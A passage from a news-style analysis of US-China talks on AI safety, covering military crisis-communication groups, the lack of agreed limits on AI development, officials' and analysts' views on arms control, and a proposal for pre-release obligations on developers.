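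The two militaries' experience suggests that this could take a while, even though ships and aircraft are much easier to define than AI incidents. Their working group on crisis communications met in Washington on 2 and 3 November, and a group on unsafe encounters at sea met in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November. The memorandum on preventing accidents that Beijing announced after the September visit was still unfinished, partly because American officials disagreed about it.

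### No limits on development

None of the agreed items would slow AI development. The two governments have not agreed on a threshold above which a model must pass a test, a legal duty to delay a release, a red line with a penalty for crossing it, or the compulsory screening of DNA orders that the London scientists asked for. Officials planned to discuss safeguards against misuse around the Shenzhen summit, so some of this may come later. A pause in training is much less likely. In Shenzhen Trump said that AI had "some bad elements" and needed watching, but also that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" it. Bessent argues that American laboratories must keep their lead to protect the country against dangerous Chinese models, an argument that makes a slowdown look like a risk.

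Some American politicians want much more. On 22 November Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, published an essay warning that humanity could lose control of superintelligence. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic congresswoman, reposted it and called on Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. She was responding to Wang's essay, not to anything from the dialogues.

Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, formerly of the National Security Council, said the modest results of the September summit might already be close to the most the relationship can accommodate. He thinks any cooperation is complicated because the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. Chan also considers an AI arms control treaty very unlikely for the foreseeable future, though he thinks Trump's confidence in the American lead makes him more willing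 to approve talks. If so, a narrowing gap might make Beijing readier to accept limits but could make Washington less willing to discuss them.

Supporters of the talks mostly defend them on narrower grounds. Chow reports that Jeannette Chu, a former export control attaché at the American embassy in Beijing, argues that talking gives Washington "visibility into where China is going". Chu also mentioned understanding China's vulnerabilities and "how to exploit" them. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University thinks the realistic aim is for each country to explain how it sees the risks and what it can do about them at home. Even McGuire accepts that dialogue could help both governments understand the risks and build some confidence.

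Abiri's proposal goes further than the September agreement without requiring a treaty. He points out that a notification channel only works after something has gone wrong, so the next subject should be what developers must do before they release a powerful system. Scientists in the dialogues have been asking for that since 2023, and Abiri thinks American policy is the obstacle.
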